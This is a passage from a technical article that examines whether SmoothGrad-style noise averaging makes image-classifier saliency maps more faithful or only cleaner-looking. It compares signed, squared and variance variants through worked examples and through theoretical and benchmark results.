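# Does noise averaging make saliency maps more faithful, or only cleaner-looking?

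## What noise averaging does to a saliency map, and what would count as faithful

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to an image classifier's output on that image. Shown as a heatmap, it highlights the parts of a photograph that moved the classifier towards "gazelle", or the part of a medical scan behind a predicted diagnosis. The simplest saliency maps are computed directly from the classifier's derivatives and look grainy, with bright specks scattered over both object and background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simple way to reduce the grain, which is to add random noise to the image, compute a map, repeat this many times and average the results. The averaged map looks far cleaner, but it may not show more accurately what the classifier relied on, and researchers have argued about this ever since.

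### Class scores and raw gradients

A neural network that classifies images computes one number per class, the class score, and answers with the class whose score is highest. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from an easy case. Suppose the score were linear, $S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$, with one weight per pixel. The size of each weight would then show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

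$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass. Without averaging, they form the raw gradient map. A large entry means that the class score is very sensitive to small changes in that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of the derivative, and for colour images they used the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

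In a photograph of a gazelle, Smilkov and colleagues found that the bright pixels of such a map only roughly matched the regions a person would pick out. They suspected that the shape of the score function was the cause. Modern image networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A function built this way resembles crumpled paper, with flat facets that meet at creases. Its slope is constant on each facet and jumps at the creases, and ordinary training does not push neighbouring facets towards similar slopes.

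The SmoothGrad paper tracks the gradient along a straight line from one image to a copy with slight noise added (standard deviation 0.01). The two images look identical to a person, and the model classifies every image along the line correctly. Yet the derivatives with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values vary widely along the line, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. So a raw gradient map can change considerably between two images that look the same and get the same label.

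Derivatives have another weakness, unrelated to grain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this problem by averaging the gradients along the straight line from a baseline image, usually a black one, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. In the one-ReLU example this gives the correct score of 1, and in general the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the image and on the baseline.

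*Guided Backpropagation*, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), instead alters the backward pass by setting negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU, so only positive influence travels back to the pixels. Raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation are the base methods whose maps noise averaging combines.

### The SmoothGrad procedure

SmoothGrad is the plainest way to do the combining, and takes a few lines of code:

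1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add it to the image.
2. Compute the base method's map on this noisy copy, for the same class $c$.
3. Repeat until there are $n$ maps, then take the mean at each pixel, signs included.

With the raw gradient as base method, that is

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_c(x) = \frac{M_c(x + \epsilon_1) + M_c(x + \epsilon_2) + \dots + M_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}$$

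where $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ are the separate draws of noise from step 1.

The noise level $\sigma$ sets how far the noisy copies stray from the image, and so which neighbourhood the average describes. At $\sigma = 0$, the result is the raw gradient map. The sample count $n$ only affects how closely the random draws approximate the average over that neighbourhood, so raising it removes only the graininess left by sampling. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, in the limit of many samples, the signed mean equals the gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

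Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level and the number of samples by eye, working mostly with Inception v3, a Google image network, on ImageNet photographs. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values in an image seemed to them to balance the sharpness of the map against the structure of the original image, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little further change beyond 50 samples.

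The defaults in common software differ from these numbers. The smoothing function in PAIR's *Saliency Library*, from the Google group behind the method, defaults to 15% noise and 25 samples. Captum's *NoiseTunnel*, the PyTorch equivalent, defaults to 5 samples and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the units of the input. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, that is the entire range, five to ten times the recommended noise. Two people who run SmoothGrad on the same model and image with the default settings of different libraries can therefore average over very different neighbourhoods.

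### The evidence of 2017

Smilkov and colleagues offered visual evidence, noting that "quantitative evaluation of a map remains an unsolved problem." They judged the maps on visual coherence and what they called discriminativity. A map is visually coherent if its highlights fall on the object and not on the background. In a picture of a monkey and a spoon, a discriminative map for "monkey" concentrates on the monkey.

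In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. Averaging also made the maps of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation look more coherent. To compare discriminativity, they took pictures with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog, subtracted one class's map from the other's and looked at how well the colours separated. SmoothGrad again looked best. They used no blind raters or scores in these comparisons.

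How a saliency map looks also depends on choices made after it is computed. Smilkov and colleagues capped extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a few outlying pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. For ImageNet, they displayed absolute values, which gave clearer maps than signed values. Some of the sharpness in saliency maps may also come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues warned that multiplying a map by the image, as Integrated Gradients in effect does, can copy an edge from the photograph into a map that had no edge there.

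A deeper problem with visual coherence as a standard is that it assumes the classifier relies on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. If the network uses the leaf as a cue, a map that highlights the leaf is right, but a judge scoring for coherence will give that map a lower score.

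### Squares and variances

Two other ways of combining the noisy maps matter as much as the plain mean, because later tests treat them very differently. Write $g_1, \dots, g_n$ for the values that the base method gives one pixel across the $n$ noisy copies, and $\bar g$ for their mean. SmoothGrad scores the pixel $\bar g$. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each value before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance:

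$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} g_k^2, \qquad \text{VarGrad} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} (g_k - \bar g)^2$$

Multiplying out the bracket in VarGrad gives $\frac{1}{n}\sum g_k^2 - 2\bar g \cdot \bar g + \bar g^2$, or the mean square minus the squared mean, and this is how Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, write it. Rearranged:

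$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k^2}_{\text{SmoothGrad-Squared}} = \underbrace{\bar g^{\,2}}_{\text{SmoothGrad, squared}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k (g_k - \bar g)^2}_{\text{VarGrad}}$$

A pixel's SmoothGrad-Squared score therefore increases with both the size of its mean gradient and the gradient's variance across noisy samples, while its VarGrad score depends only on the variance. The two scores are nearly equal where the mean is close to zero. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) report in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the mean term is small for many images and that the two kinds of map look alike in practice.

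Across four noisy copies of an image, the gradients at pixel A might be +3, −3, +3 and −3, while those at pixel B might be 1, 1, 1 and 1.

| Method | Pixel A | Pixel B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 1 | B |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 9 | 1 | A |
| VarGrad | 9 | 0 | A |

A small change to pixel A moves the class score three times as much as the same change to pixel B, but the direction of A's effect varies between noisy copies, while B's effect is the same in all of them. A's effects therefore cancel in the plain mean and the pixel vanishes from that map, whereas the other two maps rank it above B. Dividing the variance by $n-1$ would give A a VarGrad score of 12 without changing the order.

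The arithmetic can't settle which pixels the model uses more, but it does show that "noise averaging" covers methods with opposing criteria for which pixels should count. A linear model shows how odd VarGrad's criterion is. The model's gradient is the same for every input, so SmoothGrad returns the weights, which are the correct answer, SmoothGrad-Squared returns their squares, and VarGrad returns zero for every pixel.

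The name SmoothGrad has been used for more than one formula. Hooker and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant that was the default in the code released with the 2017 paper. *NormLime* (2019), which showed saliency maps to paid online raters, used that default, so the maps it labels SmoothGrad are SmoothGrad-Squared maps. Sarpong and Commey give a third formula under the name SmoothGrad, which averages the absolute values of the gradients. This formula gives pixel A a score of 3 and pixel B a score of 1, reversing the original method's order, and its result no longer equals the gradient of a smoothed model. Readers therefore need to check which formula produced any result reported for SmoothGrad.

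### Signed values and magnitudes

The ranking also depends on whether pixels are sorted by signed value or by magnitude. If a pixel C has a gradient of −2 on all four copies, brightening it lowers the class score on each one, and SmoothGrad gives it −2. Sorting by signed value puts C last, below A with its score of 0, while sorting by magnitude puts it first. This choice doesn't affect SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, because squares and variances can't be negative.

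For photographs, there is a good case for ignoring the gradient's sign and using only its magnitude. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a ball's gradients are negative when it is dark on a bright background and positive when it is white on a dark one, though the ball matters equally in both images. The sign is meaningful in MNIST, however, because its handwritten digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient marks evidence for the class.

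SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad in two ways. It discards the sign of each gradient, and because it squares the gradients before averaging them, positive and negative values can't cancel. Taking the absolute value of a finished SmoothGrad map removes only the first difference. Pixel C moves to the top of the ranking, but pixel A stays at zero because its positive and negative values have already cancelled. So if an experiment ranks SmoothGrad's pixels by signed value and SmoothGrad does worse than SmoothGrad-Squared, the cause may be the averaging or only the way the pixels were ranked.

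### Clarity and faithfulness

Visual clarity is how clean, smooth and object-shaped a map looks to a person. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model uses. A map can have either quality without the other.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that picks out sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the filter's output. The filter uses no classifier and no training data, so its picture can be crisp and object-shaped without carrying any information about the model. Conversely, a faithful map of a car classifier can look like a bad map of a car to most people. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates spurious cues with a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background.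 A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the road.

In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, particularly with SmoothGrad. Viewers know where they themselves would look, and they assume a map is correct if it agrees. Mucsányi and colleagues prefer the term soundness for faithfulness, and they doubt that any map can be completely sound, because no map much simpler than the network can list the true causes of its output. On that view, faithfulness is a matter of degree, and it makes sense to compare maps with one another.

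Faithfulness also depends on which question the map is meant to answer. The raw gradient measures exactly how the score responds to an infinitesimal change in a single pixel. If that is the question, averaging can only make the map less faithful, and Mucsányi and colleagues do describe SmoothGrad as slightly less precise locally. They add that hardly anyone wants to know why a network preferred an image to an infinitesimally different copy. People want to know which pixels the decision depended on. The gradient at a single point is a proxy for that, and averaging might improve it.

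### Two readings of the grain

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the specks in a raw gradient map. The map may be accurate, and the network may really base its decision on pixels scattered across the image. Or the specks may come from essentially meaningless local variation in the derivatives, which jump from facet to facet. They argued for the second explanation but called it a conjecture, and they allowed that the cleaner look of averaged maps might have another cause, such as random noise affecting different textures differently.

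The two readings lead to different predictions about deleting pixels. If the scattered pixels matter to the classifier, deleting those that the raw gradient map ranks highest should hurt it more than deleting the same number chosen by an averaged map, because averaging would have shifted credit from pixels that matter to regions that only look tidier. If the scattered pixels are meaningless fluctuation, the raw ranking is largely an accident of the exact point at which the derivative was taken. Averaging should then keep whatever is stable across nearby images, and deleting the pixels that the averaged map ranks highest should hurt the classifier most.

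The experiment with the almost identical images shows that derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances, but these fluctuations are a property of the network too, so they may still matter to how it decides. The textbook explanation in Mucsányi and colleagues, that the noise in the gradients cancels while the main signal stays in place, assumes that they don't.

The squared and variance versions make that reading harder to defend. If the swings are only noise, the plain mean should be the best of the three methods, since it alone lets them cancel. Pixel A's score of 9 comes entirely from fluctuation. Yet SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the plain mean on ROAR, the retraining benchmark of Hooker and colleagues. This suggests either that unsteady gradients carry information about what the model uses or that ROAR rewards something other than faithfulness.

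We can't settle this by checking saliency maps against a correct one, because no correct map exists for a network trained on photographs. As Hooker and colleagues remark, anyone who knew which pixels mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the empirical tests they could think of and concluded that none could distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from side effects of altering the image. For example, if a test deletes the top-ranked pixels, the score may fall only because the network has never seen an image with holes in it. If a test measures how much of the map lies inside a box around the object, a faithful map will look wrong when the network relies on the background. They therefore argued from axioms instead. Most later work has kept the tests and tried to control for the side effects, so the strength of the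 evidence on noise averaging depends on how well those controls work.

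## Theory: averaging explains a smoothed version of the model

A SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, so its faithfulness depends on how well that copy approximates the original. For a function of one or two variables, unlike a network trained on photographs, we can compute every map exactly and compare it with what the function does.

### The gradient of the smoothed model

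Write $f(x)$ for the class score of image $x$. Now build a second model, $f_\sigma$, whose score for an image is the average of $f$ over all noisy copies of that image:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\epsilon)], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over infinitely many draws of the noise $\epsilon$, which has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. This operation is the convolution of $f$ with a Gaussian. It replaces the score of each image with a weighted average of the scores of similar images, which blurs the model without blurring the image.

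The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)]$$

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of samples grows. According to Sarpong and Commey, the gradient and the average can be swapped if the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. ReLU networks easily meet this condition. Their score function is made of finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient is bounded, and random noise has zero probability of putting the input exactly on a boundary between pieces.

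The identity holds only for the signed mean. Reversing the sign of the model $f$ also reverses the sign of its gradient and of the smoothed model's gradient. Averaging absolute values or squares gives the same map for $f$ and $-f$, so neither map can be the smoothed model's gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of the smoothed gradient, plus VarGrad. Sarpong and Commey describe VarGrad, too, as an estimate of the smoothed gradient, but this contradicts their definition of it as a variance, because a steep linear model has a large smoothed gradient and a VarGrad of zero.

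Seo and colleagues reached the surprising conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expanded it as a Taylor series, which for a single input begins

$$\mathbb{E}\,[f'(x+\epsilon)] = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

and they found no term in it that corresponds to smoothing. But the series as a whole is the smoothed gradient, rewritten in terms of derivatives at one point. Their result for VarGrad holds up better. Its series contains no first derivative and starts with $\sigma^2 f''(x)^2$, so VarGrad measures how curved the function is, whatever its slope.

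### The slope of the best linear fit

The SmoothGrad map can also be estimated without gradients, by running the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and fitting a linear function to the scores by least squares. LIME, a widely used explanation method, works roughly like this, though it usually switches patches of the image on and off instead of adding noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise, and proves that with unlimited samples its fitted weights are exactly the SmoothGrad map.

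With one input the proof takes two steps. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the noise and the score, divided by the variance of the noise, which comes to $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon f(x+\epsilon)]/\sigma^2$. The Gaussian density $p(\epsilon)$ has the special property that $p'(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\, p(\epsilon)/\sigma^2$, so integrating by parts moves the derivative from the density to the model:

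$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int \epsilon f(x+\epsilon)\,p(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = -\int f(x+\epsilon)\,p'(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \int f'(x+\epsilon)\,p(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

Statisticians know this as Stein's lemma. *GLIME* (2023) contains the same derivation and adds that the fit approaches the raw gradient as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero.

An entry in a SmoothGrad map therefore measures how much the score rises per unit of a pixel's brightness when that pixel varies by about $\sigma$ and all the other pixels vary too. It does not measure how good the linear fit is, because even points that form a U have a best-fitting line.

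*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this interpretation to eight explanation methods. Each method fits a linear function to the model, but they differ in the neighbourhood they fit over and how they measure the error of the fit. The raw gradient fits over a vanishingly small neighbourhood, SmoothGrad over Gaussian-distributed points around the image, and Integrated Gradients along the line between the image and the baseline. Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass, so averaging its maps can't be interpreted this way.

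Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear explanation is accurate over one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best linear approximation to the model. This lower bound is large when the model is strongly curved. Which map is most faithful therefore depends on the neighbourhood. The exception is a linear model, for which one explanation can be accurate everywhere.

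### A small ripple on a steady slope

A function with two inputs shows how much the neighbourhood matters:

$$f(x,y) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x) + 2y$$

Apart from a ripple along $x$, the output rises steadily with both inputs, twice as fast with $y$ as with $x$. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, but it is steep, so the derivative with respect to $x$, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. The derivative with respect to $y$ is always 2.

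At $x = 0$ the raw gradient is (11, 2). Adding noise with standard deviation 0.01 makes $1000x$ vary by about 10 radians, more than a full period of the cosine in either direction, so positive and negative values cancel almost perfectly. The cosine averages $e^{-50}$, which is effectively zero, so SmoothGrad gives (1, 2). The square of the cosine averages ½, so SmoothGrad-Squared gives $x$ a score of $1 + 100 \times ½ = 51$.

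| Method | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 11 | 2 | $x$ |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 2 | $y$ |
| Mean of absolute gradients | 6.4 | 2 | $x$ |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 51 | 4 | $x$ |
| VarGrad | 50 | 0 | $x$ |

Which ranking is right depends on how much the inputs change. Raising $x$ by 0.0001 raises the output by about 0.0011, and the same step in $y$ raises it by 0.0002. The raw gradient predicts both changes, while SmoothGrad predicts 0.0001 for $x$, about one eleventh of the actual change. With a step of 0.1, the output rises by 0.095 for $x$ and by 0.2 for $y$. SmoothGrad predicts 0.1 and 0.2, but the raw gradient predicts 1.1 for $x$, more than eleven times the actual change.

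So a map's faithfulness depends on the size of the change the user is asking about. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that hardly anyone asks about invisibly small changes. But researchers who study adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier, do ask about them, and averaging removes the evidence they need.

SmoothGrad-Squared ranks the inputs wrongly for the larger step, putting $x$ far ahead of $y$. Taking square roots to return its scores to the scale of gradients (7.1 for $x$ against 2 for $y$) doesn't change the order. Squared gradients don't show whether the gradient's swings add up to a meaningful change in the output. For example, $\sin(10x)$, averaged over noise of standard deviation 1, gets a score of 50, the same as the ripple contributes here, although $\sin(10x)$ moves the output by up to 1 and the ripple by only up to 0.01.

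The example also shows why the number of samples matters. The variance of the gradient along $x$ is 50, so with 50 samples SmoothGrad's estimate has a standard error of 1. The true score is 1, and roughly one run in six will put $x$ above $y$ by chance. With 800 samples the standard error drops to 0.25, and with Captum's default of 5 it is over 3. Agarwal and colleagues proved a similar general bound, where the number of samples required grows with the square of the ratio of the largest gradient to the acceptable error. In their experiments on synthetic data and on datasets from areas such as shopping and finance, far fewer samples were enough.

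### Influence that cancels

Averaging cancelled gradient swings that hardly mattered in the ripple function, but the swings it cancels in $f(z) = z^2$ at $z = 0$ matter a great deal. The gradient is $2z$, which is negative for noisy copies to the left of zero and positive for copies to the right, so SmoothGrad returns 0. SmoothGrad-Squared returns the average of $4\epsilon^2$, which is $4\sigma^2$, and VarGrad returns the same value.

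The squared versions do better here. Moving $z$ by 0.1 in either direction raises the output by 0.01, so the input has influence. SmoothGrad misses this influence because the smoothed model, $z^2 + \sigma^2$, is still flat at $z = 0$, and the best-fitting line through a symmetric curve centered there is horizontal. The raw gradient is also 0 at this point, so averaging fails to recover the influence but doesn't remove anything the raw map showed.

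An image classifier's score might well fall whether a pixel gets lighter or darker. Neither a single gradient nor a signed mean of gradients can detect this dependence, which is the best theoretical argument for squaring the gradients before averaging them.

### Noise as a frequency filter

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains more generally what noise removes. It splits the model into waves of different frequencies, where frequency means how fast the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how fine or coarse the texture is across the picture.

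The derivative of a wave $a\sin(kx)$ is $ak\cos(kx)$, so taking the gradient multiplies the wave's amplitude by its frequency $k$. The ripple above had an amplitude of 0.01 and a frequency of 1000, so its gradient had an amplitude of 10. On this account, raw gradient maps look grainy because the fastest waves dominate them, even if those waves barely change the score. Averaging over noise multiplies each wave by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones.

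Together, the two effects weight each wave by $k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. This weight peaks at $k = 1/\sigma$ and is small for much slower or faster waves, so the averaging acts as a band-pass filter. The noise level $\sigma$ determines which band of the model's behaviour appears in the map. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the peak is at a frequency of 100, and the ripple at 1000 lies far outside the band.

Mehrpanah and colleagues write a formula for SmoothGrad-Squared that contains the same kind of damping. The ripple function contradicts it, as its scores for $x$ at different noise levels show:

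| Noise level $\sigma$ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 121 |
| 0.001 | 7.1 | 69.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 51 |

As noise increases, the signed score falls to the underlying slope of 1, but the squared score levels off at 51 because squaring comes before averaging and a squared wave never averages to zero. The filter account is therefore sound for the signed score but unreliable for the squared score.

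Mehrpanah and colleagues also argue that SmoothGrad-Squared maps can contradict each other when only the noise level changes, and this conclusion doesn't depend on their formula. Consider $f(u,z) = 0.2u + z^2$ at zero. The method gives $u$ a score of 0.04 at every noise level and $z$ a score of $4\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. Noise of 0.05 gives $z$ a score of 0.01 and ranks $u$ first, while noise of 0.2 gives $z$ a score of 0.16 and ranks it first. Both noise levels are within the range people use for pixel values from 0 to 1. Both rankings are defensible, since $u$ moves the output more for steps below 0.2 and $z$ moves it more for larger steps. But a user who sees a map without its noise level can't tell which case it describes.

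They propose two remedies, neither of which requires the user to choose a noise level. One picks the level whose frequency band best matches the model's own spectrum. The other, SpectralLens, averages squared maps over noise levels from 0 to 1, so its map combines explanations of differently smoothed versions of the model.

They give three reasons for squaring. First, when the noise is symmetric around the image, the plain mean captures only the odd part of the function, the part that changes sign when the step is reversed. The bowl $z^2$ is entirely even, so it contributes nothing to the mean. Second, an averaged gradient can change sign as the averaging range grows (they prove this for Integrated Gradients), so at some range in between, the score is exactly zero and the ranking is useless. Third, squaring prevents positive and negative values from canceling when maps from several noise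 levels are added together.

The first point is a real limitation of SmoothGrad. The second is weaker, because a change of sign can be correct. For $f(z) = z^3 - 0.03z$ at zero, SmoothGrad is $3\sigma^2 - 0.03$, which is negative when $\sigma$ is below 0.1 and positive when it is above. Both signs match the function, since raising $z$ by 0.1 lowers the output and raising it by 0.3 increases it. The third point counts against SmoothGrad only if the cancelled swings matter for the size of input change being studied, which they don't in the ripple function.

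Mehrpanah and colleagues support the argument with a deletion test on ImageNet, which removes the top-ranked pixels one at a time and where a lower score is better. SmoothGrad scored 0.179 and SmoothGrad-Squared 0.157. But they ranked the plain gradients by signed value, with the sign reversed, so the gap could come from the ranking alone. Their two remedies, which improve consistency, scored 0.187 and 0.169, both worse than ordinary SmoothGrad-Squared.

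### The explanation gap

If a SmoothGrad map describes a substitute model, one can try to measure how far the substitute has drifted from the original. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define an "explanation gap" for this purpose. It is the squared difference between the gradients of the two models, added up over the data:

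$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the substitute, which for SmoothGrad is $f_\sigma$. Many explanation methods leave their substitute implicit, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the change in expected frequency from the raw gradient map to the processed map as a proxy for the gap. A map's expected frequency is the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their power, and it is high when the map is grainy.

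The reported values are averages over 1,000 images, scaled by 10,000. The convolutional network (CNN) was trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with ReLUs | .390 | .286 | .104 |
| CNN with softened ReLUs | .202 | .196 | .005 |
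| ResNet-50 | .263 | .247 | .017 |
| ViT-B16 | .222 | .221 | .001 |

SmoothGrad removes about a quarter of the expected frequency on the ReLU network, 6% on ResNet-50 and almost none on the transformer. Evidence from small convolutional networks may therefore not carry over to transformers.

In the study in the second row, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same kind of network with rounded versions of the ReLU, and the raw gradient maps became smoother without any averaging. Across ten random seeds on each of several datasets, maps grew grainier as the rounding decreased. They also give a theoretical argument that links graininess in the map to sharp transitions in the function the network has learned. The grain therefore reflects the shape of the learned function, not an error in computing the derivative. The network's decision may not depend on those transitions, however, because a sharp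 feature can have hardly any effect on the output, as the ripple function shows.

We can't use the gap to answer that question, because the raw gradient is always perfectly faithful by that measure. It uses no substitute model, so $\tilde f = f$ and the gap is zero. For the ripple function, the squared difference at the origin is 100 for SmoothGrad and zero for the raw gradient, even though the raw gradient's prediction for a step of 0.1 is off by a factor of more than eleven. A large gap means that a map differs from the raw gradient, which shows unfaithfulness only if we already assume the raw gradient is the truth.

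The proxy is even looser, because expected frequency doesn't change when a map is shifted or rotated. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that a raw gradient map turned upside down would have no gap, even though it would point at the wrong pixels. Integrated Gradients scores .396 on the ReLU network, a gap of only .007, so its maps are about as grainy as raw gradients, but they may highlight different places.

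Other recent work doesn't share the premise. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) takes the success of averaging methods as a hint that local averages may reveal meaningful directions more clearly than the gradient at a single point. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to clean up its maps but acknowledges that nobody is certain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

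### Predicting what a change will do

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid the raw gradient as a reference and ask how well a map predicts the model's response to actual changes. One first chooses a set of perturbations $I$, for example replacing random squares of the image. Multiplying the map $\Phi$ by the perturbation gives a predicted change in the score, and running the model gives the true one. The average squared error is the infidelity:

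$$\text{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I \cdot \Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\right)^2\right]$$

Under this definition, which map is more faithful for the ripple function depends on the step size. For a step of 0.1 in $x$, the raw gradient's squared error is about 1 and SmoothGrad's is about 0.00003. For a step of 0.0001, the raw gradient has the lower error, by an even wider margin. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that as single-pixel steps shrink to zero, the raw gradient is the map with the lowest infidelity.

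Their other measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in a map when the image is perturbed by at most a small distance $r$. Low sensitivity alone doesn't show that a map is faithful, since a method that returned the same map for every image would score zero. It therefore matters whether averaging can lower sensitivity without raising infidelity.

For sensitivity the result needs no special assumptions. The max-sensitivity of the averaged map is at most the average max-sensitivity of the base maps around the image. For infidelity, Yeh and colleagues prove that

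$$\text{INFD}(\text{averaged map}) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average INFD of the base maps nearby}$$

Both constants compare averages over the noisy copies:

- $C_1$ is small when the model responds to the perturbation in much the same way on every noisy copy, while the base maps of those copies predict that response badly.
- $C_2$ is never above 1, and it is small when the prediction errors of the base maps have different signs on different copies, so that averaging cancels them.

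The theorem guarantees that smoothing helps when the fraction is below 1. If $C_1$ is 0.04, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.6. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, but the denominator reaches zero at $C_1 = 1/4$, so the bound is informative only below that. The bound also compares the averaged map with base maps at nearby inputs, and Yeh and colleagues assume that the base map at the image itself has similar infidelity.

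Averaging helps when the maps fluctuate much more than the model's responses do. The ripple function meets this condition for steps of 0.1, where the response is nearly the same on all noisy copies but the gradients vary widely. With tiny steps, the condition fails for any model if the base method is the raw gradient. The response to a tiny step is the gradient times the step, so the responses fluctuate exactly as much as the maps, and $C_1$ is 1.

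The measurements of Yeh and colleagues mostly agree with the theory, but the gains are smaller on photographs. On MNIST digits, with a noisy baseline as the perturbation, SmoothGrad cut the infidelity of the raw gradient from 4.12 to 1.84 and its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. For photographs, they multiplied the maps by the image and perturbed random squares. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 and sensitivity did not change. On ImageNet, averaging made the maps much steadier but barely better at predicting what the model would do. Sensitivity fell by half, from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24, and for Guided Backpropagation it stayed at 0.15. A map that Yeh and colleagues optimised for these square perturbations reached an infidelity of 0.04.

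### Stability and its price

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, find that more noise means less fidelity. This seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues, but the results are compatible because the two papers define fidelity differently. Ye and Farnia define the fidelity error as the distance between the averaged map and the unaveraged one. They prove that this error is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of input values and the constant depends on the network's weights.

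The error doesn't have to rise with noise just because its upper limit does, and for a linear model it stays at zero. But when Ye and Farnia measured the error on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, it grew steadily with the noise level. Like the explanation gap, this result shows how far averaging moves a map from the raw gradient, but not whether the map is better for it.

Their other bound is on stability, meaning how little a map changes when the network is trained on slightly different data. For SmoothGrad, the upper limit on instability falls toward zero as the noise level $\sigma$ grows. To test this, Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50s on separate halves of a million ImageNet images and compared their maps for the same test pictures, using 15% noise and 100 samples. They measured the maps' similarity with SSIM, which scores how alike two pictures look, and with the overlap between each map's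 500 highest-ranked pixels, as a fraction of all the pixels in either set.

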